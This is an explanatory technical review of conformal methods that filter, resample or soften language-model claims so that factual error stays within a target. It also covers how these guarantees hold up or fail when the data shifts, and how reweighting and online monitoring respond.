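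Two simpler methods did worse. One runs the ordinary filter and then deletes any remaining step that depended on a removed one. The extra deletions push coverage above the target, so this method keeps fewer claims at a given target. The other assumes that every step depends on the one before it, so deleting step 2 of a ten-step solution also deletes the next eight. On MATH, it kept fewer claims at most targets.

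The second dataset, FELM, contains model answers labeled for factuality. The researchers used its word problems that require reasoning. Coverage on these problems was slightly off target, and the ordinary filter fell short of every target. Treating each solution as a straight chain worked better than on MATH, probably because more of the solutions were close to straight chains.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues suggest that incorrect graphs or the lack of direct labels may have caused the small miscalibration on FELM. Incorrect graphs seem an unlikely cause, because the experiment used the same graph-based labels to set the thresholds and to grade the results. Ties or chance are more plausible explanations.

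### How good the graphs were

Rubin-Toles and colleagues checked the first ten GPT-4o graphs against graphs they had drawn by hand. The GPT-4o graphs needed 1.8 changes on average to match, and all ten met the conditions for the upper bound. With only ten graphs checked, about a quarter of all GPT-4o graphs could still fail them. GPT-4o also performed worse on solutions with many steps. Graphs from Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, needed 10.7 changes on average, and only four of ten met the conditions.

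On ten problems, the GPT-4o graphs appeared more useful than the hand-drawn ones. GPT-4o also drew arrows between wrong steps, which the conditions don't require. If a wrong step happens to lead to a true statement, such an arrow stops the filter from keeping the statement without the wrong step.

This method doesn't suit biographies, because their claims don't support one another. A person's birthplace, for example, doesn't follow from their profession. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues asked for dependency graphs of FActScore biographies, the graphs made no sense and contained loops.

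### Completing a filtered solution

Filtering for coherence didn't make complete solutions more common. At α = 0.1, 64% of the error-free filtered answers contained the correct final answer, the same share as with the ordinary filter. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B also graded the filtered answers as correct or erroneous, and they made fewer mistakes on the coherent ones. Rubin-Toles and colleagues take this as a sign that coherent answers are easier to check, but they didn't test this with people.

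They also gave the filtered solutions back to the model and asked it to fill in what was missing. The table shows the percentage of new solutions that contained an error. For the original solutions, it was 28%.

| Error level α | After completing a coherent solution | After completing an ordinary filtered solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10% | 26% |
| 0.10 | 11% | 17% |
| 0.15 | 14% | 19% |

At the strictest level, a solution with gaps hardly helped the model, while a coherent beginning cut the error rate by almost two-thirds. The coverage guarantee doesn't apply to the completed solutions, because the model adds steps that no filter has checked.

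### Stopping before a doubtful step

If an early step in a solution is wrong and every later step depends on it, generating the whole solution before filtering it wastes computation. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models*, therefore check the solution as it is generated. After each new step, their system calculates a risk score for all the steps so far. If the score exceeds a calibrated threshold, the system stops and returns the steps it had already accepted.

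The risk score has two parts:

$$S(U) = B(U) + \lambda\,|U|$$

U is the solution so far, and |U| is its number of steps. B(U) is a small neural network's estimate of the risk, based on the shape of the graph and the frequency scores of the steps. The constant λ adds a fixed penalty for each step.

The penalty is meant to keep the score from falling as the solution grows. Suppose B is 0.4 after one step, 0.7 after two and 0.5 after three. Adding λ = 0.2 for each step gives totals of 0.6, 1.1 and 1.1. It is impossible to compute a λ that works for every possible question, so Wang and colleagues estimate one from the calibration solutions. On MATH, a large enough λ eliminated all the decreases they measured. But if λ is too large, the score mostly reflects the number of steps, and the system stops easy and hard solutions at a similar length.

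The method offers two guarantees. The "no-false" guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − α, none of the returned steps is false. Calibrating it involves recording the risk score when the first false step appears in each calibration solution that has one, then setting the threshold so that only a share α of these scores fall at or below it. The "no-miss" guarantee is that the returned steps include every true one, though some false ones may remain.

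For both guarantees, Wang and colleagues require a score that never falls, but the no-false guarantee doesn't seem to need this condition. A system that stops the first time the score crosses the threshold can return a false step only if it accepted the first false step, and calibration limits how often that happens. The no-miss guarantee does need the condition, because a temporary rise in the score could stop the system too early.

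The table shows results for MATH, for the school-level word problems in GSM8K, and for questions about world knowledge. Each cell gives coverage first.

| Dataset | Target | No-false: coverage, steps kept | No-miss: coverage, steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 90% | 90.8%, 35% | 89.4%, 7% |
| MATH | 95% | 94.3%, 22% | 94.7%, 3% |
| GSM8K | 90% | 92.1%, 27% | 90.2%, 4% |
| GSM8K | 95% | 95.3%, 18% | 94.5%, 2% |
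| World knowledge | 90% | 89.9%, 25% | 90.0%, 10% |
| World knowledge | 95% | 94.8%, 14% | 95.7%, 6% |

Excluding false steps removed most of the solution, and few steps could be removed if every true step had to stay. The learned risk estimate was not always the best option. On MATH at the 90% target, using the riskiest step's score for B kept 36% of steps with 94% coverage.

The 35% retained on MATH isn't directly comparable to the 80% that Rubin-Toles and colleagues report. Wang and colleagues calibrate the no-false threshold only on solutions that contain an error, which is stricter than allowing errors in 10% of all solutions. Stopping at a doubtful step also discards every later step, including any that don't depend on it.

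The guarantee depends on both the labels and the graph that the system builds. If the graph misses a dependency, measuring coverage won't detect the omission. The graph may matter little for simple problems, though. In a check of 50 GSM8K solutions, 45 were straight chains in which each step depended only on the one before.

In another experiment, the system rewrote a risky step and continued instead of stopping. With Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, this corrected 43% of the wrong answers and spoiled 16% of the right ones. Filtering after the solution was complete corrected 12% and spoiled 70%.

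Wang and colleagues describe the result as an average improvement in accuracy of 18.77%, but that number is the share of wrong answers corrected minus the share of right answers spoiled, averaged over six tests. The two shares have different denominators, so their difference doesn't measure the change in accuracy. If 80 of 100 answers were right to begin with, correcting 43% of the other 20 would gain about nine answers, but spoiling 16% of the 80 would lose about 13, and accuracy would fall. The coverage guarantee doesn't extend to the rewritten solutions.

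### Self-correction for scientific text

A system that finds a bad step can also replace it. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (Mo, Tan and Zhang, July 2026) describes such a method for scientific text. The method checks each step against fixed rules such as conservation of energy, has a language model assess it, and compares the text with any equations or images. Each check produces a risk score, and the highest weighted score determines whether the step passes. If the step fails, the model discards it and writes a new continuation from the accepted steps.

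In one example, a model analyses a block on a slope and writes that the normal force does work. The normal force acts at right angles to the block's motion, so it does none. The system rejects the claim and has the model continue from the earlier steps.

After the corrections, the method uses a graph to select a set of steps, much as Rubin-Toles and colleagues do. The stated guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − α, every selected step is true and has support. It assumes that the questions are exchangeable and that the same deterministic procedure builds every graph. Determinism isn't strictly necessary, because a procedure with some randomness also preserves exchangeability if every case goes through it. The calibration answers must go through the same checks and corrections as new answers.

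Mo and colleagues also state a theorem that every step accepted before the first rejection is correct. In their proof, they equate passing the check with being true, so the theorem holds only for a checker that never accepts a false step.

On PhyX, a set of physics problems with images, the method reportedly achieved 91.7% scientific validity at α = 0.1, compared with 76.8% without it. Only 50.1% of the final answers were correct, up from 45.8%, so the reasoning was evidently often sound even when the answer was wrong. At a 90% target, the method kept 80% of claims, compared with 65% for a filter that treats claims separately. Each problem took an average of 2.2 attempts, 16 checks and 53 seconds.

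The paper closely follows the definitions and proof of Rubin-Toles and colleagues, but these results are weaker evidence than theirs on MATH. Some of the paper's numbers conflict. For example, it gives GPT-4's accuracy on PhyX as both 43.5% and 45.8%. It also says the method consistently beat recent reasoning models in accuracy, but its table shows 48.9% for the method on MATH and 71.2% for DeepSeek-R1.

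### Choosing among complete answers

Emmenegger and colleagues avoid gaps by leaving each answer intact and controlling which answers the model may return. GPT-4o scores each claim on the assumption that the earlier ones are correct, and the product of these scores is the answer's score. The rectangle solution would score 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.25. Another solution with four steps, each scored 0.95, would score about 0.81. A cut-off of 0.6 would reject the first solution and accept the second.

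The model writes 20 answers to each question. The system picks at random from those that reach the cut-off, with some chance of abstaining by replying that it doesn't know. The researchers call this posterior sampling because it draws from the model's answers on the condition that they pass.

Before the cut-off applies, abstention has a fixed weight β, and the 20 answers share the remaining 1 − β. If a share a of the answers pass, the probability of abstaining is

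$$\frac{\beta}{\beta + (1-\beta)\,a}$$

With β = 0.1, as in the experiments, the system abstains 10% of the time if all 20 answers pass, 18% if ten pass and 69% if only one does. If none pass, it always abstains.

The probability of returning a false claim follows from the same weights. If b is the share of the 20 answers that pass but contain a false claim, the risk is

$$H = \frac{(1-\beta)\,b}{\beta + (1-\beta)\,a}$$

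If ten answers pass and two of them contain a false claim, the risk is 0.09/0.55, or about 16%. Tightening the cut-off can temporarily raise the risk by rejecting a correct answer before a faulty one. Emmenegger and colleagues therefore follow Angelopoulos and colleagues and replace each question's risk at each cut-off with its highest value at that cut-off or any stricter one. They then calibrate the average risk in the usual way.

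Averaged over questions, the probability that the returned answer contains a false claim is at most α, with abstentions counted as correct. The method needs no graph. The guarantee is exact when the system chooses from a fixed batch of answers, the same size as in calibration. If the system keeps generating until an answer passes, the proof gives the same bound only as the number of calibration answers per question grows.

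Calibration needs many more labels than deletion does, because annotators have to check all 20 answers to every calibration question. For the biographies, there were more than 12,000 texts to check, so the researchers used GPT-5.4 to label them.

### Deletion compared with resampling

Emmenegger and colleagues compared their method with Mohri and Hashimoto's on 682 biographies from FActScore and 500 MATH problems. Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model from 2024, wrote the answers. Each of ten random splits used 50 questions for testing and the rest for calibration. In their version of the deletion method, each sentence counted as one claim, and no model merged the surviving sentences. Both methods met their coverage targets.

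On MATH, deletion left many solutions incomplete at targets of 60% and above, meaning they didn't reach the correct final answer. Resampling lost fewer complete solutions, even though every abstention counted as incomplete. The share of its returned solutions that were complete rose as the target became stricter. The study didn't include Rubin-Toles and colleagues' graph-based deletion, so it shows an advantage only over ordinary deletion.

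GPT-5.4 rated the biographies from 1 to 5 on completeness, fluency and helpfulness. When the researchers left out abstentions (answers such as "I don't know who that is"), resampling kept ratings higher than deletion did at strict targets, mainly because the resampled biographies were more complete and helpful. When they included abstentions, deletion received higher ratings. A biography missing half its facts can still tell a reader who someone was, which an abstention can't do.

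Deletion shortens most answers a little, while resampling returns full answers to easy questions and refuses many hard ones. The share of true claims was similar, but the biographies that resampling returned were slightly more likely to contain at least one false claim. Whether a refusal is better or worse than a shortened answer depends on the use, and the study included no human readers.

Resampling also can't help when the model can't produce a good answer. If all 20 sampled biographies of an obscure athlete describe an invented career, the only safe choice is to abstain.

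### Making a doubtful claim vaguer

Deletion works badly for an answer with a single claim, because it leaves nothing. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme instead make the claim less specific. For example, if a model answered that Los Angeles is the largest city in the United States by population, the method would replace "Los Angeles" with "a coastal city", which is also true of New York, the correct answer.

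The method first samples many answers to the question and merges those that mean the same thing, such as "New York" and "NYC". It starts a set with the most common answer and adds similar ones until the set accounts for a chosen share of the samples. For example, if the most common answer to a question about the date of Brexit is 2020, the method adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 was sampled more often, because nearby dates are easier to describe together. A language model then writes a claim that fits the answers in the set and excludes the others.

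Jiang and colleagues found that this last step works better if the prompt presents the answers as the beliefs of someone who may be wrong. If the prompt presents them as facts, the model tends to ignore the false ones and writes a claim that is too narrow.

The share of samples that the claim has to cover controls how vague it becomes. Jiang and colleagues choose this share with Learn then Test, which can limit the average error rate of the rewritten claims even though a rewrite meant to be vaguer isn't always implied by the more specific one. One of the researchers checked rewrites for 53 questions by hand, and they matched the intended groups of answers with a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.91. By answering less specifically, a 7-billion-parameter model was more factual than GPT-4o on a difficult set of questions.

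This guarantee applies to single claims, so it is much weaker than coverage for a long answer. Vague claims are also of limited use in a calculation. A reader may accept that the rectangle's area is between 40 and 60 square metres, but that range isn't enough for a later step that needs the exact area.

### What the reader receives

The table shows what each approach might return for the rectangle problem if the system doubts step 2.

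| Approach | Possible result | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | Steps 1, 3 and 4 | No false step remains |
| Coherent deletion | Step 1 | Every remaining step is true and has support |
| Stopping during reasoning | Step 1 | No returned step is false, according to the labels |
| Self-correction | Step 1, a new step 2 and new steps after it | Every selected step is true and has support |
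| Resampling | A different complete solution, or "I don't know" | No false step in the returned answer |
| Vaguer rewriting | "The area is between 40 and 60 square metres" | A limit on the average error rate of claims |

Coherent deletion suits a student who wants a reliable start, since step 1 is correct and leads to the next step. Someone who only needs the area would prefer resampling, which returns either a full solution or a clear refusal. In a biography, most facts stand alone, so the reader loses little beyond the deleted facts with ordinary deletion. Vaguer wording can save some of those facts, since "born in the 1870s" is more useful than no date of birth.

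## Tests under changed conditions

Most of the coverage figures so far come from random splits, which guarantee exchangeability. In everyday use, both the questions and the system that answers them change over time. The threshold stays fixed after calibration, so coverage is no longer guaranteed to stay near the target.

### Changes that break exchangeability

Several ordinary changes can make new answers differ from the calibration answers:

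- New topics: the model may make more mistakes, or more convincing ones, on an unfamiliar subject.
- A new model version: a better model makes fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be more plausible and score higher.
- A different claim splitter: if the old splitter treated "Lincoln was born in Idaho in 1810" as one claim and the new one makes two, one false claim becomes two.
- Altered prompts: a request for more detail produces more claims, and rewording the scorer's prompt can move every score.

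Coverage depends on the number of false claims as well as their scores. If each false claim independently has a 5% chance of scoring above the threshold and being kept, filtering removes every false claim from about 90% of answers that contain two and about 74% of answers that contain six.

If only the scores of true claims change, coverage stays the same, though the filter may keep more or less text.

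### When false claims start to score higher

The earlier example had nine calibration answers and, at α = 0.2, a threshold of 0.70. Suppose an update makes the model's mistakes more convincing, so that false claims score 0.2 higher, up to a maximum of 1. The updated model answers nine similar questions, and the filter keeps the old threshold of 0.70.

| Safe threshold before | Safe threshold after | Covered at 0.70 after the update? |
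|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.35 | Yes |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | Yes |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 0.35 | 0.55 | Yes |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | Yes |
| 0.55 | 0.75 | No |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | No |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | No |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | No |

The threshold covered eight of the nine answers before the update and five afterwards. Users would see no sign of the drop, because the filter still deletes claims and returns fluent text.

Recalibrating on the nine new answers raises the threshold to 0.90, the eighth smallest of the new values. This restores the guarantee, but the seven-claim answer from the earlier example now keeps one claim instead of three. If the update had raised the scores of true claims by the same amount, recalibration would have removed few additional claims.

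### A threshold from GPT-4 on other models' answers

To test a mismatch between calibration and test models, Chen and colleagues calibrated filters on 50 of the GPT-4 examples that Mohri and Hashimoto had labelled, then filtered answers from three small open models: Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and SmolLM2-360M. For comparison, they also calibrated on 50 answers from the model that wrote the test answers.

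With the GPT-4 calibration set, coverage often fell below the target, especially when the target was strict. For Qwen3-4B, the drop was largest in mathematics. Some entailment scorers still reached the target on that model's answers, but they kept few true claims. The same scorers did worse on Llama-3.2-3B's answers, so their success with Qwen3-4B doesn't show that entailment scores are robust in general.

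Chen and colleagues conclude that calibration data must come from the same generator and scorer as the system in use. This is sound advice, but their test changed more than the generator. In Mohri and Hashimoto's data, GPT-4 wrote the answers from memory and split them into claims, which the two researchers labelled by hand. In the new test, the models wrote with reference texts, and gpt-5-nano split and labelled the answers. Any of these differences could have moved the safe thresholds. Coverage also varies a good deal by chance when the threshold is set on only 50 answers, even without a mismatch.

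### Inserted false claims

In a harsher test, Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in each test answer with plausible false ones. They gave gpt-5-nano the question, the reference text and a claim, and asked it to turn the claim into a mistake that a model might make. They then used a second prompt to check whether the model could have produced the new claim, and generated another if the answer was no.

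They then repeated the test with false claims in the calibration set too. The table summarises the direction of the results, which the paper shows in graphs.

| False claims inserted in calibration | False claims inserted in test answers | Coverage | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10%, 25% or 50% | Fell sharply, and further as the share rose | Very strict targets raised coverage but left little power |
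| 10% | 25% | Still far below target | Not the main problem |
| 25% | 25% | Back near the target | Far fewer non-empty answers |
| 50% | 25% | Met the target cautiously | Very restrictive filtering |

The pattern was similar for biographies, mathematics and search questions. In mathematics, coverage dropped quickly even when only 10% of the claims were replacements, probably because changing one number can make a step false without making it look odd. The non-empty rate also fell most steeply in mathematics after the researchers added false claims to the calibration set.

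Much of the drop in coverage comes from the number of inserted false claims, which can push coverage below 90% even with a fairly good scorer. Suppose each inserted claim independently has a 20% chance of scoring above the threshold. The filter then removes all of them 64% of the time with two insertions, 33% with five, and 11% with ten.

The recovery in the third row was also predictable, since equal shares of inserted claims make the two sets exchangeable again. The fall in non-empty answers is more informative because it shows that the scorers gave many inserted claims scores as high as those of true claims. Only a threshold that removed both could meet the target. A user would also need to know the share of false claims in advance, and coverage fell below the target when the assumed share was too low.

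This was a stress test of the scorer. The researchers edited the claims after the model had written its answer, so the results don't show how often a misleading document would lead a model to write such claims.

### Kotte's transfers between datasets

Kotte tested the effect of applying a threshold to a different kind of text. These experiments again used structured outputs rather than long prose, and the system gave or withheld each output whole. The target was an average error of at most 10% among the outputs it gave.

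| Calibrated on | Used on | Error before filtering | Runs that missed the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| News text | Social media | 40–53% | 5 of 6 |
| News text | Wikipedia | 43–63% | 5 of 6 |
| Trivia questions | Google searches | 75–84% | 4 of 4 |

A fixed threshold missed the target in 14 of 16 runs, and the two runs that met it came from a model that gave almost no outputs. On social media data, 67% of the outputs that the largest model (72 billion parameters) gave were wrong.

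The failures can't all be due to the shift. Kotte could rarely certify a 10% error rate on these tasks even when the calibration and test data came from the same dataset, because the models made so many mistakes. A claim filter could still meet its target on tasks this hard, but probably by returning many empty answers.

### Reweighting when only the mix changes

If the new questions are of familiar kinds in different proportions, the old calibration answers can still be useful. Each one gets a weight w, equal to how common its kind of question is now divided by how common it was in calibration. The threshold q is then the lowest value for which

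$$\sum_{i:\,r_i>q} w_i + w_{\text{new}} \ \le\ \alpha\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i + w_{\text{new}}\right)$$

where r_i is the safe threshold of calibration answer i. With equal weights, this is the ordinary procedure.

Suppose that in the original nine-answer example, the three answers with the highest safe thresholds are about obscure people and the other six are about famous ones. If half of the new questions are about obscure people, each answer about an obscure person gets a weight of 1.5 and each of the others gets 0.75. These weights raise the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90.

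Weights based on the questions can correct the threshold only if the model is as reliable as before on each kind of question. A new model version may not meet that condition, even if the questions stay the same.

Large weights also waste data. The number of equally weighted answers that would give similar precision is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If 2% of 1,000 calibration answers are about obscure people but half of the new questions are, weighting the calibration answers to match the new questions reduces the effective sample size to about 78.

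When nobody has defined the groups, a classifier can estimate the weights. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a procedure that converts old and new prompts into lists of numbers and trains a classifier to tell them apart. If the two batches are the same size and the classifier gives an old prompt an 80% chance of being new, that prompt's weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4. The procedure needs prompts from the new source but no labels for them.

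Noh and colleagues tested reweighting on claim filtering. They sorted medical answers by their agreement with resampled answers, then calibrated on the more consistent ones and tested on those more prone to hallucination. A classifier estimated the weights from the agreement scores and the lengths of the questions and answers. The researchers then drew a new calibration set from the old one, picking answers with high weights more often, and ran MACI on it. Each cell in the table gives coverage, then retention.

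| Target | Risk of false claims | Without reweighting | With reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Low | 68%, 83% | 76%, 72% |
| 80% | Medium | 65%, 77% | 84%, 56% |
| 80% | High | 77%, 62% | 75%, 67% |
| 90% | Low | 85%, 57% | 93%, 35% |
| 90% | Medium | 82%, 55% | 94%, 27% |
| 90% | High | 88%, 39% | 89%, 38% |

Reweighting helped most in the medium-risk group, where coverage had been 15 percentage points below the 80% target, but two groups still missed that target. At the 90% target, claim retention after reweighting fell by more than a third in the low-risk group and by half in the medium-risk group, though Noh and colleagues call retention "comparable".

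The classifier distinguished the two sets 89% of the time, which means few calibration answers resembled the test answers. Drawing those few repeatedly adds no new information, which may explain why some groups overshot the target and others fell short.

### Protection against a range of mixes

A user who can't predict the new mix can use thresholds that work for many mixes at once. The fitted thresholds in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* have this property, because their guarantee holds for every weighted sum f of the chosen features. If f is never negative, rearranging the guarantee gives

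$$\frac{E\big[f(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{covered}\}\big]}{E\big[f(x)\big]} = 1-\alpha$$

The left side is coverage when questions with features x become more or less common in proportion to f(x). In the example above, f is 0.75 for famous people and 1.5 for obscure ones. A fit with a constant and a feature for obscure people covers every mix of the two groups, so nobody has to estimate the new proportions.

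The user has to name the relevant features before calibration, and the calibration set must contain examples from each group. The guarantee doesn't cover a topic that no feature describes or a model that has become less accurate within a group.

### Fresh labels

Unlabelled questions can show that the topics have changed, but not whether the model has started to get them wrong. In *CS-WCP*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) prove a version of this for predictions with two possible labels. Without labels from the new source, a method that guarantees 90% coverage however the correct labels change must return at least 1.8 labels on average, which is close to always returning both.

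They tested reweighting on language models that judge whether answers are correct. The study covers 336 transfers between tasks, all at a 90% target.

| Method | Average coverage | Transfers below 90% | Labels returned, out of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reweighting | 88.2% | 128 | 1.61 |
| Reweighting that allows for uncertain proportions | 96.2% | 48 | 1.87 |
| Reweighting tuned with 60 labels from the new task | 98.4% | 11 | 1.92 |

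The 60 labels prevented most of the remaining failures, but the method then usually returned both possible labels. The equivalent for a claim filter would be shorter or empty answers.

Recalibrating a claim filter from scratch takes more than 60 labels, but a smaller sample can show whether recalibration is necessary. Suppose someone checks 100 filtered answers each week and raises an alarm if 16 or more contain a false claim. The alarm would go off about 4% of the time if coverage were still 90%, and about 87% of the time if coverage had dropped to 80%.

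With weekly checks, however, the chance of at least one false alarm over a year is about 88% even if nothing changes. Sequential tests avoid this problem by accounting for repeated checks.

### Monitoring for errors

One kind of sequential test works like a bet that the error rate is below the target. The stake starts at 1, and after each output with error r it grows or shrinks by a factor of

$$1 + \kappa(\alpha - r)$$

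where κ is the size of the bet. With α = 0.1 and κ = 0.5, a correct output multiplies the stake by 1.05 and a completely wrong one by 0.55. If the true error rate is 10% or more, the stake has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10. A system could therefore wait until the stake reaches 10 before it releases any outputs. That takes at least 48 correct outputs.

Kotte applied a monitor based on such tests to the 16 transfers, and it never missed the target. The monitor withholds outputs whenever it can't certify that the error rate is low enough. Since the models' error rates on the new datasets were all far above 10%, it must have withheld many outputs. Kotte reports that it released 65–97% of outputs in other experiments, where the target was achievable.

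The monitor also needs the correct result for every output, including those it withholds. Kotte proves that no method can guarantee the target under arbitrary change if it receives results only for the outputs it releases. In practice, someone would have to keep checking answers before users see them.

### Updating the threshold after each answer

Online updating adjusts the threshold continuously instead of waiting for an alarm. A simple version for a claim filter is

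$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \gamma\,(e_t - \alpha)$$

where e_t is 1 if filtered answer t contains a false claim and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a failure raises the threshold by 0.045 and a clean answer lowers it by 0.005. The threshold holds steady when one answer in ten fails.

Adding up the steps over T answers gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t = \alpha + \frac{q_{T+1}-q_1}{\gamma T}$$

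If scores lie between 0 and 1, the threshold can't rise much above 1, because a threshold above 1 removes every claim and an empty answer never fails. After 1,000 answers, the share of failures is therefore at most about two percentage points above α, even if the data aren't exchangeable. *Practical Advantages of Online Conformal Prediction for Data Streams* (2026) describes the best-known method of this type, Adaptive Conformal Inference, which adjusts the working error level and has a similar long-run guarantee under any shift.

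The guarantee covers only the average over time. A filter could fail on every question about a new drug for a week and still meet the guarantee by returning empty answers later.

Kotte also tested online updating on the 16 transfers with seven step sizes, and every step size missed the target in 14 runs. But the update rule in the paper has the wrong sign: an error lowers the threshold, so the system releases more outputs after a mistake. The results are consistent with this sign error, because at the main step size the system withheld 10% or less of its outputs in eight runs, all with error rates within two points of the unfiltered rate. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how a rule with the correct sign would perform. Kotte also reports that updating reduced missed targets from 15 of 25 settings to one when data changed gradually, which is hard to reconcile with the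 published rule.

Kotte also objects that, whichever direction the rule is adjusted, online updating controls an average error that counts withheld outputs as error-free. A system that withholds most of its outputs can therefore meet the target even if many of those it releases are wrong. Claim filters have the same problem, because an empty answer counts as error-free.

*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) tests a system that answers ten-option multiple-choice questions by returning a set of options. The set should miss the correct option at most 10% of the time. When philosophy questions became much more common, a fixed threshold missed it 48.6% of the time, while online updating missed it 10.7% of the time. However, online updating gave less useful answers, because its sets contained 8.9 options on average, compared with 5.7 for the fixed threshold.

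### Where the feedback comes from

*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) points out that most online methods assume the correct answer becomes known after every prediction. This is realistic for weather forecasts, but someone has to check the claims in a biography. The update above requires only checking whether a false claim survived, and empty answers need no checking.

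Some newer methods need less feedback. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) describes one that works when each label is available only with a fixed probability. A company could similarly check one in 20 answers at random and update the threshold using only those, but the threshold would take about 20 times as long to respond to a change.

*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) uses users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings to learn when a model should decline to answer. The method accepts or rejects whole answers rather than single claims. These ratings are a weak substitute for fact-checking, because someone who asks when a politician was born usually can't tell whether the date is wrong.

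### Benchmarks and the models tested

These results all come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. The medical tests used questions about symptoms and drugs, but no doctors or patients acted on the filtered answers. The studies also didn't measure coverage on live questions, where topics, prompts and model versions can all change together.

The models tested are also well behind the best ones in use in late 2026. Chen and colleagues' shift tests used models with 360 million to 4 billion parameters, Kotte used models with 3 to 72 billion, and Noh and colleagues filtered medical answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Small models do better when they have a good source. Given the right Wikipedia page, Qwen3-4B wrote adequate biographies of little-known people about as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, two leading models of 2025.

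Stronger models should need less filtering, but they can make a change in topic harder to guard against. If 95% of a model's calibration answers contain no false claims, a filter with a 90% target deletes nothing. If users then move to a topic where only 60% of answers contain no false claims, the filter would still delete nothing, and coverage would fall to 60%.
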